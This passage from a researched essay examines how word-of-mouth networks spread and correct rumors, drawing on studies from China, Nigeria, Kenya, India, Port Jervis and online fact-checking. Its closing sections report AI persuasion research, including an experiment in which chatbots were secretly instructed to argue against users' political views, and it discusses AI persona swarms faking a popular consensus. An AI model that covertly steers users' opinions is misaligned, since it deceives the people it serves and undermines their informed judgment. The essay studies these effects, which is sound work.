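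Where newspapers had reported no corruption cases, people with access to the grapevine were more likely to call local corruption common. The statistical model's coefficient was 0.357, which would raise the chance of that answer from 50% to 64% for someone otherwise equally likely to give either answer. Personal experience of corruption had a coefficient of 0.802, which would raise the chance from 50% to 79%. The grapevine's estimated effect shrank as newspapers reported more cases, reaching zero at around four or five.

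Newspaper coverage of corruption was associated with seeing corruption as less common, which seems backward. Zhu and colleagues explain that the Communist Party made newspapers present each case as an isolated lapse and a success for the authorities.

They also describe grapevine news as often full of speculation and deliberate distortion, but the survey can't support that, because it measured what people thought about corruption and nobody knows how much there was. The grapevine moved opinion in the same direction as firsthand experience did, while newspapers moved it the other way, which is some reason to suspect the grapevine was closer to the truth. But people who already thought their officials were corrupt may simply have been more interested in gossip about them.

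About 22% of respondents gave no opinion on corruption in local government, compared with 54% for the central government. Zhu and colleagues cite research that attributes such non-answers in China mainly to a lack of information rather than fear.

### What happens when the government denies a rumor

After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, a rumor spread that the family of a foreign victim had received 30 million euros in compensation, while each Chinese victim's family got 915,000 yuan, or about $145,000. The government replied that it had treated all the victims the same, but ordinary people could not check the payments.

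In *A War of (Mis)Information*, Huang (2017) used such rumors in two experiments with Chinese internet users. The first split 631 people into five groups. One group read no rumors, another read two, and the other three read the two rumors followed by a rebuttal of one or both. The second repeated the design with different rumors and 799 people. Most participants were in their twenties.

The rumors lowered trust in the government, and Party members believed them almost as readily as other people did. The rebuttals generally made people less likely to believe the specific story but often failed to restore their trust. As Huang explained on the political science website Good Authority, people who read the denial about Wenzhou became more doubtful about the 30 million euros but not about the claim that the government favored foreigners. With only about 125 people in each group, the first experiment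 could have missed a modest recovery in trust. Still, the result makes sense, because the participants had other reasons to think the government treated people unfairly, and a denial about one payment didn't address those reasons.

Huang found that a rebuttal could restore trust if it came with solid, vivid evidence or if a public figure known to be independent endorsed it. When an official denies every embarrassing story, true or false, the denials are not evidence that any particular story is false. A denial from an outspoken critic is strong evidence, because the critic would normally be glad to see the government embarrassed. Governments can't use such endorsements often, because a critic who keeps defending them will stop looking independent.

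False good news can also raise support for a government. *Political fact-checking and its effects on public attitudes* describes an experiment in which 2,236 people in China read falsely positive news about the economy and air pollution. Their support for the government rose, and credible corrections did not undo the increase.

People become less willing to believe official denials after one turns out to be false. Wang and Huang (2021), in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, tested this with a rumor about car registration policy. One group read only the rumor, another also read an official denial, and a third also learned that the rumor was true after all. The denial worked at first. But according to the website Big Think, three weeks later people from the third group were much less likely than new participants to believe a government denial of another rumor. Caplow's soldiers treated unreliable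 comrades in much the same way.

A denial can also stop people from talking without changing what they think. *Wedging and Chilling* (Zhang and Gao, 2025) compared online behavior before and after an official rebuttal during an episode of internet activism in China. People, especially dissenters, shared much less information afterward, but their beliefs stayed largely the same. If the same thing happens in person, it weakens the reasoning that "I would have heard by now," because a worker whose colleagues have stopped mentioning a story can't tell whether they no longer believe it or are afraid to repeat it.

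The absence of a denial is hard to interpret too. According to *Addressing the "Elephant in the Room"* (2021), early in the COVID-19 outbreak the Chinese government chose to refute rumors that had no political implications. A sensitive rumor could therefore go unanswered whether it was true or not. When a deadly fire broke out at Beijing's Changfeng Hospital in 2023, news of it began to appear in the media only after a Party-controlled newspaper published an official bulletin. Until then, anyone who could see the hospital knew more than the newspapers were reporting. China Media Project's *The Vicious Cycle of Rumor in China* (2023) argues that such controls make rumors more valuable.

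### People close to the fighting

Two groups of researchers have studied what civilians in war zones believe, and their results seem to support different conclusions. For *Rumor Has It* (2017), Greenhill and Oppenheim surveyed people in areas of Thailand and the Philippines with active insurgencies. They found that people were more likely to believe a rumor if it fit their worldview, if they felt threatened, or if they had heard it before, but found no evidence that education, income, age or gender made a difference.

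The third factor is a disadvantage for in-person networks, because people in a close community often hear the same story many times from one original source.

Silverman, Kaltenthaler and Dagher (2021), in *Seeing is disbelieving*, are more encouraging. They argue that people's beliefs also depend on how close they are to events, and that those near the action have the means and the motive to see through lies. They combined a survey of Iraqis with records of the US-led Coalition's airstrikes against the Islamic State, and found that people exposed to the strikes tended to have more accurate beliefs about the air campaign. Silverman (2024), in *Understanding the Appeal and Limits of Misinformation in War*, says the people who resist such lies have "skin in the game."

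The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Greenhill and Oppenheim asked who accepts unverified claims, whether or not the claims are true, while Silverman and his colleagues looked at false beliefs about particular events. Feeling threatened is also different from being nearby, since a family fifty miles from the nearest bomb can be terrified but unable to check claims against what they see.

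The Iraqi evidence has two weaknesses as a guide to word of mouth. The Coalition didn't choose its targets at random, so people in bombed areas differed from other Iraqis in politics and religion as well as in what they had seen. The researchers also measured people's own exposure to airstrikes, but not whether witnesses convinced anyone else.

Living near an event also helps people judge only some parts of a story. In April 2017, a chemical attack killed dozens of civilians in the rebel-held Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Two days later, Syria's foreign minister said that the army had hit a rebel arms depot containing chemical weapons, a denial that Silverman recounts in *The Problem of Factual Misinformation and Misperception in War*. Residents were well placed to know whether there had been a depot, but they couldn't identify a nerve agent by looking at its victims or know who had given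 the order. People in Damascus had to choose between the two sides' competing accounts, and *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones (2020)* argues that such contests between elites make it harder for civilians to evaluate new information.

### The polio boycott in Kano

During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the drug company Pfizer tested an experimental antibiotic on children in Kano, the largest city in northern Nigeria. Eleven of the roughly 200 children in the trial died, and some families said nobody had told them it was an experiment. Seven years later, when health workers were going door to door in Kano with free polio drops, a rumor spread that the drops contained HIV or drugs to make girls infertile.

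People in Kano consulted those they trusted, as members of a good network are supposed to do. A mother who was unsure about the drops could ask her neighbors, her imam and perhaps a doctor. But several imams opposed the vaccine, as did Datti Ahmed, a physician who led an influential Islamic council, so even asking someone with medical training could have reinforced the rumor. People could also cite the Pfizer trial, which had really happened, as a reason for suspicion. The Nigerian social scientist Ayodele Jegede, who studied the boycott, notes that free medicine at the door also seemed strange to people who struggled to get basic treatment at a clinic.

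These advisers had usually earned her trust on other matters, such as whether a trader was honest or a road was safe. None of them could tell what was in a vial by looking at it. If the drops did cause infertility, no one would notice for more than a decade. The advisers were relying on the same memory of 1996 and the same few public figures, so their agreement was weak evidence.

Kano's government suspended polio vaccination in 2003 and resumed it about eleven months later. Nigeria's recorded polio cases rose from 355 in 2003 to 782 in 2004, and the virus spread from the north of Nigeria to many countries that had been free of it. Assurances from the federal government and the World Health Organization did little to end the boycott. The state accepted the vaccine again once it could get doses from a manufacturer in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country that people in Kano had less reason to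 suspect. This is close to Huang's exception for rebuttals from an independent source.

A rumor in China in 2016 also grew out of a real scandal. Dealers had illegally sold expired or badly stored vaccines, and people began to say that these could cause serious illness or death. The World Health Organization replied that the main risk was that the vaccines wouldn't work. According to *Spread science education to quash rumors* (2016), an opinion piece in the state-run newspaper China Daily, many people kept spreading the rumor, and some refused to have their children vaccinated. They had good reason to distrust the dealers but were mistaken about the effects of a spoiled vaccine.

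Local talk is bad at detecting a vaccine's side effects, even if everyone is honest and repeats stories accurately. Suppose 2% of young children fall seriously ill in any given week, and a mother's acquaintances would tell her about any illness among 200 recently vaccinated children. She has a 98% chance of hearing about at least one child who fell ill within a week of vaccination if the vaccine is harmless, and an almost 100% chance if it doubles the risk. Hearing such a story is therefore almost no evidence that the vaccine is harmful, even though the story is true and she may know the child.

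She could learn more by counting the sick children she hears about. She would expect about four if the vaccine is harmless and about eight if it doubles the risk. But she would need to know how many children normally fall ill, which is hard to learn from friends because people rarely call to say that a child is well.

### Strangers and missing children

Rumors about child abduction can lead crowds to kill people within hours. In October 2013, a missing boy's body turned up on a beach on Nosy Be, an island off Madagascar, and people said that organ traffickers had killed him. A crowd killed two European men and a Malagasy man. No evidence has emerged that any of them had trafficked organs.

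The islanders were right that a boy had disappeared and died, and his family's neighbors had every reason to pass that on, but they had no witness to his death. Very old Malagasy stories about foreigners who steal hearts or livers offered an explanation. According to Ellis, British missionaries reported as early as 1824 that people feared them as kidnappers. Ellis adds that many Malagasy sincerely believed such stories and were terrified by them. The body on the beach would have seemed to confirm what people had heard since childhood, much as a shot from an unseen Belgian soldier confirmed what German troops had heard about 1870.

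In July 2018, villagers in Rainpada, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, beat five men to death on suspicion of kidnapping children. The men belonged to a nomadic community and had come to the village on its market day. Talk and WhatsApp videos about kidnappers had been circulating in the district for some time. The villagers could confirm each other's fears, and nobody there could vouch for the five men. A phone call to the men's home district might have settled whether they were kidnappers. In-person networks are likely to be least accurate about outsiders.

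### A service that makes the phone call

Fighting between Orma herders and Pokomo farmers killed more than 100 people in Kenya's Tana Delta in 2012 and early 2013, and rumors about planned attacks made it worse. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian organization that tries to prevent mass atrocities, then set up a service there called Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?"

Someone who hears that men in the next village are collecting weapons can text or call the service, or tell a trained local volunteer. Staff log the report and decide how urgently it needs checking. They then contact people close to the supposed event, including other volunteers, local officials and the police. When they have an answer, they send it to people in the affected area, and the volunteers pass it on in person.

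Una Hakika has some advantages over Boston's wartime rumor clinic. It can limit its answer to places where the rumor is already circulating, so it is less likely to introduce a false story to thousands of new people. It also has volunteers in different communities, which matters because a Pokomo farmer who fears an Orma attack may have no Orma friend to ask. But it depends on staff and volunteers whom both groups trust. First Draft, an organization that helped journalists deal with misinformation, concluded from Una Hakika's experience that existing tensions and prejudices help rumors start and spread.

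It is still unclear whether the service makes people's beliefs more accurate or prevents violence. The Sentinel Project (2021) describes how it monitored its work in three other countries. In February and March 2021, interviewers went door to door in the Democratic Republic of Congo's North Kivu province and in two South Sudanese cities to record conditions for later comparison. In Rhino Camp, a refugee settlement in Uganda, they could compare answers with a survey from the start of the project, but even there, something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, could have caused any change. A much better test would be to start the service in some villages before others and ask people in all of them about the same true and false rumors.

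### What neighbors are in a position to know

Word of mouth is most reliable about recent events that many people nearby could have seen, such as a riot, a fire or a closed road. It is also fairly reliable about the conduct of people whom members of a network deal with repeatedly. It is much less reliable about hidden causes, other people's intentions and events that nobody in the network can observe.

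People can check only some medical claims against what they see themselves. In late 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a SARS-like disease, and the authorities reprimanded him for spreading rumors. He was right about the danger, and other doctors in the city could compare his warning with what they saw in their own patients. When people later told each other that an herbal medicine called Shuanghuanglian prevented COVID-19, they had no comparable way to check, because someone who took it and stayed healthy would probably have stayed healthy that week anyway.

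People can check even less of what they hear about distant politics. During the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, a Chinese doctoral student at Harvard claimed that a bodyguard had shot Premier Li Peng in the leg. Several American television programs reported this as news. According to Zhu and colleagues, the student later admitted spreading the story to force China's leaders to appear in public. Discussing the story would not have brought a crowd in Beijing any closer to the truth, because only a few people had access to Li.

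A single story often mixes claims of both kinds. In 1984, the people of Antananarivo had excellent evidence that a riot had taken place and many people had died. The figure of more than 50 deaths was less certain, since no witness could see the whole city. If people also discussed who had planned the violence, most were guessing.

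## How quickly can news and corrections travel face to face?

News of the Antananarivo riot started with thousands of eyewitnesses. Suppose instead that one person in a city of a million knows something, and that everyone who knows it tells one randomly chosen person a day. Two people know after the first day, four after the second and about a thousand after the tenth. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited* has a formula for this process, which goes back to the mathematicians Frieze and Grimmett. In a population of n people, *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) puts the time until everyone has heard at roughly

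log₂(n) + ln(n)

days. For a million people, that is 20 + 14, or 34 days. The tighter bounds in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* (2020) put the average between about 32 and 37 days.

The first term covers the early stage, when the number of people who know doubles almost every day. Later, most of the people they tell already know. Once nearly everyone is spreading the news, someone who hasn't heard it still has a 37% chance of hearing nothing on a given day, and it takes about 14 more days to reach the last person. But about 57% of people know by day 20, 95% by day 23 and 99% by day 25. Since shared knowledge requires many people to know something, but not everyone, 23 days is a fairer figure than the 34 it takes to reach everyone.

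### More contacts, and the same contacts

News spreads faster when each person tells more people, but each additional contact helps less. If everyone who knows the news tells three people a day, it reaches the whole million in about 15 days. If they tell ten, it takes about a week. *Towards Constant Time Multi-Call Rumor Spreading on Small-Set Expanders* (2025) proves that when each of n people exchanges news with k others per round, the time needed grows no faster than the logarithm of n to base k. By that measure, going from ten contacts to a hundred only halves the time.

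Asking helps too, especially once most people have heard the news. According to *On spreading rumor in heterogeneous systems* (2016), the number of uninformed people falls much faster when people ask for news than when they wait to be told. If 1% of people haven't heard and each asks one random person, only about one person in 10,000 will still be uninformed. If people who know tell one person a day and those who don't know ask one, the 34 days fall to about 16.

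Real people mostly talk to the same few others, which slows the news down. *Rumor Spreading on Random Regular Graphs and Expanders* (2010) gives a formula for how quickly news spreads when everyone has the same fixed number of contacts. If each person who has heard the news tells one contact a day, it takes about 37 days to reach a million people with ten contacts each, and 46 days with four.

That formula assumes that contacts are scattered at random, whereas friends tend to know each other. *Tight Bounds for Rumor Spreading with Vertex Expansion* (2013) describes an extreme case in which two groups are joined by a single friendship, and everyone within each group knows everyone else in it. The time needed is then proportional to the size of the groups instead of its logarithm. With 500 people in each, news would cover the first group in about 15 days. But the one member with a friend outside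 would pick that friend on only one day in 500, so the news would take well over a year, on average, to reach the second group. In practice, she might call that friend first if the news concerned him.

### The afternoon Kennedy died

People pass on shocking news the same day. On November 22, 1963, the first reports that President Kennedy had been shot reached California at about 10:30 a.m., and the announcement of his death followed an hour later. For *Diffusion of News of the Kennedy Assassination*, Greenberg (1964) interviewed 419 adults by telephone in a northern Californian city of about 200,000. Eighty-eight percent had heard of the shooting before the announcement of the death. According to History of Information's *The Assassination of John F. Kennedy*, 68% of Americans knew within half an hour.

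Exactly half of those who heard the news early heard it first from another person, as did three quarters of people at work. Most of those who heard it in person while out shopping or traveling heard it from strangers. A third of all respondents discussed the news with at least 15 people that day.

These conversations were so effective partly because many people had already heard the news on radio or television. In the model, if a tenth of the population knows at the start, six rounds of telling raise the share to 94%. If only one person knows at the start, reaching that share takes 23 rounds. Greenberg calls the assassination a limiting case, since every broadcaster was covering the same event at once. It also happened during working hours, when many people had colleagues nearby. It is therefore a poor guide to how fast people could spread news without broadcasters.

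The explosion in North Bay is a better guide because so many people witnessed it. Lawson and Butts report that Dalrymple found news traveled very quickly along the short chains she traced when a relatively large share of the population had seen the event, and that the basic fact of the explosion survived retelling. She could trace only some of the chains, and long ones are harder to trace, so the limit of eight links may be somewhat too low.

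Having many witnesses also makes the news more accurate. In the million-person model, news from a single witness passes through about ten links on average to reach a given person. If a tenth of the people saw the event, the average is about two, so there are far fewer chances for copying errors.

### Sounding the alarm and finding out

The 1955 false alarm in Port Jervis shows that spreading a warning is different from establishing whether it is true. At about 11:15 on a Saturday night, a fire truck drove through town announcing over its loudspeaker that the dam had broken. Researchers later interviewed 107 randomly chosen residents, of whom 78 had heard the alarm before any denial. Half of them had heard it by about 11:30. Roughly four in five heard it first from a relative, a friend or a stranger, and the message hardly changed as it spread. About a quarter of the town fled.

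Nobody in Port Jervis could see the dam, so officials contacted people who were there, and denials began at about 11:40. Before deciding whether to leave, 33 of the 78 tried to check the story themselves, mostly with officials. Some turned on the local radio station and found it off the air.

Officials also deliver warnings in person, which has its own delays. In a survey published by UDFCD, a flood-control district in the Denver area, 47% of the people warned to evacuate got the warning from a knock on the door. Some residents mistook the officials for prowlers and called the police, and their calls clogged the lines. They would have been less likely to make that mistake with a neighbor they knew, but a neighbor might not have known which streets were in danger.

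### Telling five villagers or all of them

Many useful facts are more complicated than "the dam has broken." In November 2016, the Indian government abruptly withdrew all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86% of the country's currency by value. It then changed the rules for exchanging them more than fifty times in seven weeks. Nearly everyone knew about the withdrawal, but a quarter of the villagers in one survey wrongly thought they could still swap old notes at a bank counter, and 15% believed the government was withdrawing the 10-rupee coin as well.

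That December, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (*When Less Is More*, 2023) tested ways of explaining the rules in 225 villages in the state of Odisha. They gave printed pamphlets either to every household in a hamlet or to five households that neighbors had recommended as good at spreading information. In some hamlets but not others, they also let everyone know who had received the pamphlets.

About three days later, the researchers tested villagers' knowledge of the rules and asked how many people they had discussed the subject with. They also offered villagers a choice of gifts, including an old 500-rupee note and a promise of 200 rupees in valid money. The old note was worth more because there was still time to deposit it, so choosing it suggested that a villager understood the rules. The figures below combine the average for the first group with the estimated effects of the other treatments.

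| Who received pamphlets | Did everyone know who had? | Conversations per person | Knowledge score | Chose the old note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five households | No | 0.63 | 0.566 | 5.9% |
| Five households | Yes | 1.27 | 0.597 | 10.7% |
| Every household | No | 1.34 | 0.594 | 12.7% |
| Every household | Yes | 0.49 | 0.575 | 6.6% |

Telling everyone openly led to the fewest conversations, 61% fewer than openly telling five households. It also led to slightly less knowledge, even though every household had the pamphlet.

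Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to embarrassment. If everyone knows that a man has received the pamphlet, asking a neighbor about it suggests he didn't understand it or didn't bother to read it. If only five households have it, nobody thinks less of him for asking. In a later survey of 102 people in another state, 85% said they had held back from asking acquaintances about the policy for fear of being judged.

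Villagers who received a pamphlet without knowing that everyone else had it talked more than almost anyone, which is hard to explain if people with a pamphlet simply have less need to talk. Making it public knowledge that every household had the pamphlet reduced conversation more when the pamphlet contained two facts than when it contained 24, which makes sense if it is more embarrassing not to understand something short.

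The effects on knowledge were much smaller than those on conversation. The 3% gap in knowledge between openly telling everyone and openly telling five households could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.06). The researchers also had less than a month to plan and run the experiment, and they made some mistakes in the field. The best-supported finding is that publicity can discourage people from asking questions, which in-person networks rely on to check claims.

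### Corrections have to catch up

A correction has to reach the people who heard the falsehood, and it usually starts later. People may also be less eager to pass it on, which matters more than the late start. Suppose a falsehood and its correction start on the same day in the city of a million. Everyone who has heard the falsehood tells one person a day, but those who have heard the correction tell one person every other day, on average. By day 20, the falsehood has reached 57% of the city, while the correction has reached about 3,300 people, or one in 300. The correction doesn't reach half the city until day 34.

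People who spread news face to face usually know whom they told, so they can take a correction to the same people. A woman who mistakenly told six neighbors that the bridge was down knows which six to go back to. If everyone who repeated the news did this, the correction would pass along the same chains and reach everyone who had heard it.

There isn't much evidence that people pass on corrections. In Port Jervis, all 78 people who had heard the alarm later heard a denial, and most heard several, but only about a quarter of them passed one on. Officials delivered nearly 80% of the denials whose source the researchers could identify, mostly by loudspeaker and radio. 62% of people had believed the alarm the first time they heard it, while 45% believed the denial after hearing it from a single source. This caution was reasonable, because believing a false denial could have been fatal, while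 doubting a true one only meant getting home later.

Online corrections often fail to reach the right people too. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) tracked 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections. Fact-checkers addressed 47% of them. The median fact-check came out four days after the story first appeared, and on average 79% of the posts about a story came before its fact-check. Fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation about these stories, and people nearly always shared them within their own political camp. Wack and colleagues also cite a study of the 2016 election, in which fewer than 3% of people exposed to an article with misinformation also read its fact-check.

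### How fast online corrections are now

Social media companies have since tried to speed up corrections by asking users to write them. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers add context to misleading posts through Community Notes. X shows a note only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is a sensible test of independence, but it takes time.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that a post's first helpful note appeared a median of 15.3 hours after the post. The average was 65.7 hours because some notes came very late. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) put the average at 26 hours. These figures come from different samples, but they all suggest that most of the audience sees a post before its note appears. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on Community Notes, cites an estimate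 that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience after 15 hours. When posts reached their half-life, only 13.5% of the notes that raters found helpful were in place. Notes reduce reposts by nearly half once they appear, but people who saw the post earlier won't see the note unless something brings them back to the post.

X publishes about 9% of proposed community notes and Meta about 6%, according to Laprevotte. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health posts never gathered enough votes for a verdict either way. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on health or politics were more likely to.

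AI has made Community Notes easier to write, and X has allowed AI note writers since July 2025, but people still have to rate the notes. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of submitted notes rose 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35%. The total number of ratings therefore barely changed. Laprevotte tested a rule that would publish many more notes with the existing ratings, but the notes that X also published would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

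Port Jervis got its first denials about 25 minutes after the fire truck's announcement, far sooner than X users typically get a note. Its officials had one story to check and could contact people at the dam. A face-to-face network would probably have taken much longer than 15 hours to correct a claim about a distant war, with nobody local to ask.

### Which decisions can wait

Slow verification is good enough for many purposes. A family history, a land boundary or a list of political prisoners is still useful if it takes weeks to check, and the Chronicle's readers could use reports two months old. Someone deciding whether to hire a builder can usually spend a few days asking the builder's former customers. Waiting is also fairer when a rumor accuses a neighbor of theft, provided nobody is in immediate danger.

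People can't wait that long to decide whether to evacuate. If staying through a real flood would be 100 times as bad as spending a needless night away, leaving is worthwhile when the chance of a flood exceeds 1%. One fairly reliable neighbor's word, which raised the Lancaster resident's estimate from 10% to 31%, would be more than enough. Nearly 90% of those who fled Port Jervis lived in the area that had flooded the week before, so most of them had good reason to leave first and check later. But repeated false alarms make people less likely to leave when a dam really breaks.

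In a bank run, by contrast, accurate information may not protect the person who has it. A depositor may know that her bank is sound, but if enough others believe a rumor and withdraw their money, the bank can still run out of cash. She needs to know that the other depositors also know it is sound, and private conversations are unlikely to assure her of that within hours. A public announcement by a deposit insurer can assure her, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. In the Odisha villages, the same kind of publicity discouraged questions, but a guarantee that deposits are safe needs much less explanation than the exchange rules did.

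There may be no time to correct a false story that appears just before an election. With a median delay of four days, a fact-check of a story that appears on the Saturday before a Tuesday election will typically come after the polls have closed, if it comes at all. Wack and colleagues found that fact-checkers addressed 37% of stories that arose before election day and 58% of those that arose afterward. For stories about obstacles to voting, the rate was 19%. Neighbors can help with some of these, since anyone who has just voted can say whether the polling place is open, but they are much less able to tell whether a recording of a candidate released the night before is genuine.

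## How does fabricated online content enter face-to-face talk?

Most people in an in-person trust network also go online, and they repeat what they find there in conversation, usually in good faith. Neighbors may talk about a recording of a candidate, for example, even if they can't tell whether it is genuine. Listeners then have trouble telling the online content apart from news that a friend witnessed.

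False online rumors affected people offline before generative AI too. In March 2019, attackers in the Paris region dragged two men out of a van and beat them because of a social media rumor that people in white vans were kidnapping children, according to Dialogues économiques' *Social networks* (2025).

### One clip, three conversations

Suppose someone fabricates a clip in which a candidate for mayor tells donors that she will close the town's maternity ward. A pharmacist sees it in her feed on Saturday night. She still has some clues to where it came from, including the account name, the date and other users' comments. The clip may also contain a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies it as AI-made. But as Ferrara notes, forgers can remove or weaken watermarks, and plenty of synthetic media never had one.

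At lunch on Sunday she tells her family, "I saw her say she's closing the maternity ward." She honestly describes what she saw, but she leaves out the account name, the date and the comments, and her family has no clip to examine. On Monday her brother-in-law tells the other drivers at a bus depot, "My sister-in-law runs the pharmacy, and she says the maternity ward is closing."

The drivers have trusted the pharmacist's advice for years, and they assume that someone who works in health care would know. She knows a lot about medicines, but everything she knows about the ward comes from twenty seconds of video. The story also no longer mentions the candidate, so a driver who reads on Tuesday that a video of the candidate was fake may not connect it with what he heard at work.

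Two other drivers say they have heard the same thing. Both saw the clip on their own phones and didn't copy anyone, so the depot seems to have three separate witnesses, but the three accounts together provide no more evidence than the clip does.

This kind of false agreement is likely whenever a clip is popular. If a tenth of a town's residents have seen it and mention it, someone who talks with 15 residents at random has a 79% chance of hearing about it and a 45% chance of hearing it from at least two of them. Staying offline doesn't protect her, and it means she never sees the account name or the comments.

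### Two steps from the internet

The pharmacist is what sociologists call an opinion leader. In *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld described a two-step flow, in which information goes from the media to people who take an interest in a subject, and from them to everyone else. Someone who is bored by politics can save a lot of effort by asking a friend who follows it. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) cites a survey in which 41.7% of Americans said they got information from friends or colleagues every day.

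Opinion leaders follow the news more closely than their friends do. That is why people consult them, but it also gives them more chances to come across fabrications. Someone who wants to mislead a town can reach much of it by deceiving its opinion leaders.

In their paper on African politics, Schroeder and colleagues apply the two-step flow to places such as Mali and Ethiopia, where many people are offline. Those who are online include many of the journalists, civil servants, teachers and religious leaders who shape national debate, and their posts supply material for radio talk shows and conversation. If a swarm of AI personas convinced them that a view was popular, they could pass that impression on to people who have never used the internet. A villager who heard it from a teacher would not see the cues that might have exposed the personas, and an online correction might never reach him.

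Limited internet access also makes such a campaign harder, because the personas can't reach most villagers directly. They depend on teachers and radio hosts, who use their own judgment and have reputations to protect.

Much of the background to this argument has been observed. Internet access is uneven, and people in Mali and Ethiopia already fight over the news online. In Mali, state forces, armed groups and foreign governments push competing accounts of the war, while in Ethiopia the state organizes much of the online campaigning. In one survey of Malian journalists and other media professionals, about 68% worried about censorship or censored themselves, especially on security and justice. This weakens a check that might stop a false claim before it reached the radio. Researchers have also reported a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI to post on X.

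The idea that people will pass an AI-invented consensus on to others offline is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe no case of it, and they say there is no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect operations run by people using AI tools to come first, partly because language models still perform worse in many African languages than in English. That weakness makes foreign personas easier to spot, but it also makes automated moderation less reliable. Part of the forecast seems likely to hold, since teachers and radio hosts already repeat what they read online. Researchers could test the rest by asking people in villages without internet access about claims that had appeared only online.

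### What people leave out when they relay the news

Carlson measured how much news survives this kind of relay. In July 2015, 150 people read a *New York Times* article about the presidential candidates, and each wrote a message telling others about the candidates. Another 150 people each read one of those messages and wrote their own, and a third group of 150 did the same with the second group's messages.

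The first group passed on only about 3% of the article's 228 pieces of information. After that, the messages shrank slowly, from an average of 53 words to 43. Allport and Postman's volunteers had also lost the most information at the start.

Carlson's coders counted about 65 distortions per person in the first group, nine in the second and eight in the third. These figures make the messages sound much less accurate than they were, because the coders counted every number that people left out or made vague, such as by writing "many Republicans" instead of "17 Republicans". The coders also disagreed too often for the exact counts to be reliable. Plainly false statements were rare, so people mostly made the news vaguer. Vagueness is still a problem when a story is fabricated, because a listener needs names, dates and numbers to check it.

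In a later experiment, 492 people read a Reuters article about US economic growth in early 2017 and wrote what they would tell someone about it. Their messages averaged 37 words. Donald Trump, a Republican, was president, and Republicans passed on more of the good news while Democrats passed on more of the bad. Yet 74% said they were trying to inform the other person objectively, and fewer than 2% said they were trying to mislead.

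Carlson then gave about 1,000 American adults six true-or-false questions about the economy, had them read either the article or one of the messages, and asked the questions again. People who read the article got about 0.4 more questions right than before, and people who read a message improved significantly less. But people who read messages from what Carlson calls ideal informants, who belonged to the reader's party and knew more than the reader did, learned about as much as people who read the whole article, and the writer's knowledge mattered more than the writer's party.

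This is encouraging for in-person networks, with some reservations. The gains were small, and participants began with an average of 3.3 correct answers, barely more than the three expected from guessing. The writers and readers were also strangers who couldn't ask each other questions. Most importantly, Carlson measured the writers' knowledge by testing them on an article that was accurate. If the article had been fabricated, the same test would have given the highest scores to the writers who had absorbed the most false information.

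Partisan slant can spread the same way. *No Need to Watch* (2018), by the political scientists James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain, compared people who watched partisan news with people who only discussed the subject with viewers. Discussion changed the non-viewers' opinions, and the effect depended on whether the group was all of one party or mixed. Carlson cites the experiment as evidence that conversation can amplify a program's bias. Carlson's 2024 book reaches a similar conclusion about news people pass on to each other. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Through the Grapevine*, such news becomes sparser, more biased and less accurate, but also more likely to get people involved in politics.

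### How far AI moves the members themselves

A chatbot can also influence a network by persuading one of its members. She may then argue for her new view at lunch without mentioning the chatbot.

AI is very good at persuading people who will talk with it at length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. They measured how much people agreed with a position before and after the conversation, using a 100-point scale. The AI moved people about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points, professional canvassers about 7 and ordinary people about 5.

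The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). Someone could easily leave such a conversation and repeat several false claims without knowing which ones were false.

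When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. All the persuaders were strangers communicating by text, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a trusted friend talking in person.

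Few people have long political arguments with a chatbot unless they are paid to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views during more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

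Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily have been chance, though a broader three-question measure showed a very small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. When the chatbot did bring it up, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had suggested more opportunities received more than twice as many of the chatbot's arguments for basic income but were no more persuaded. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased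 and were less willing to keep using it.

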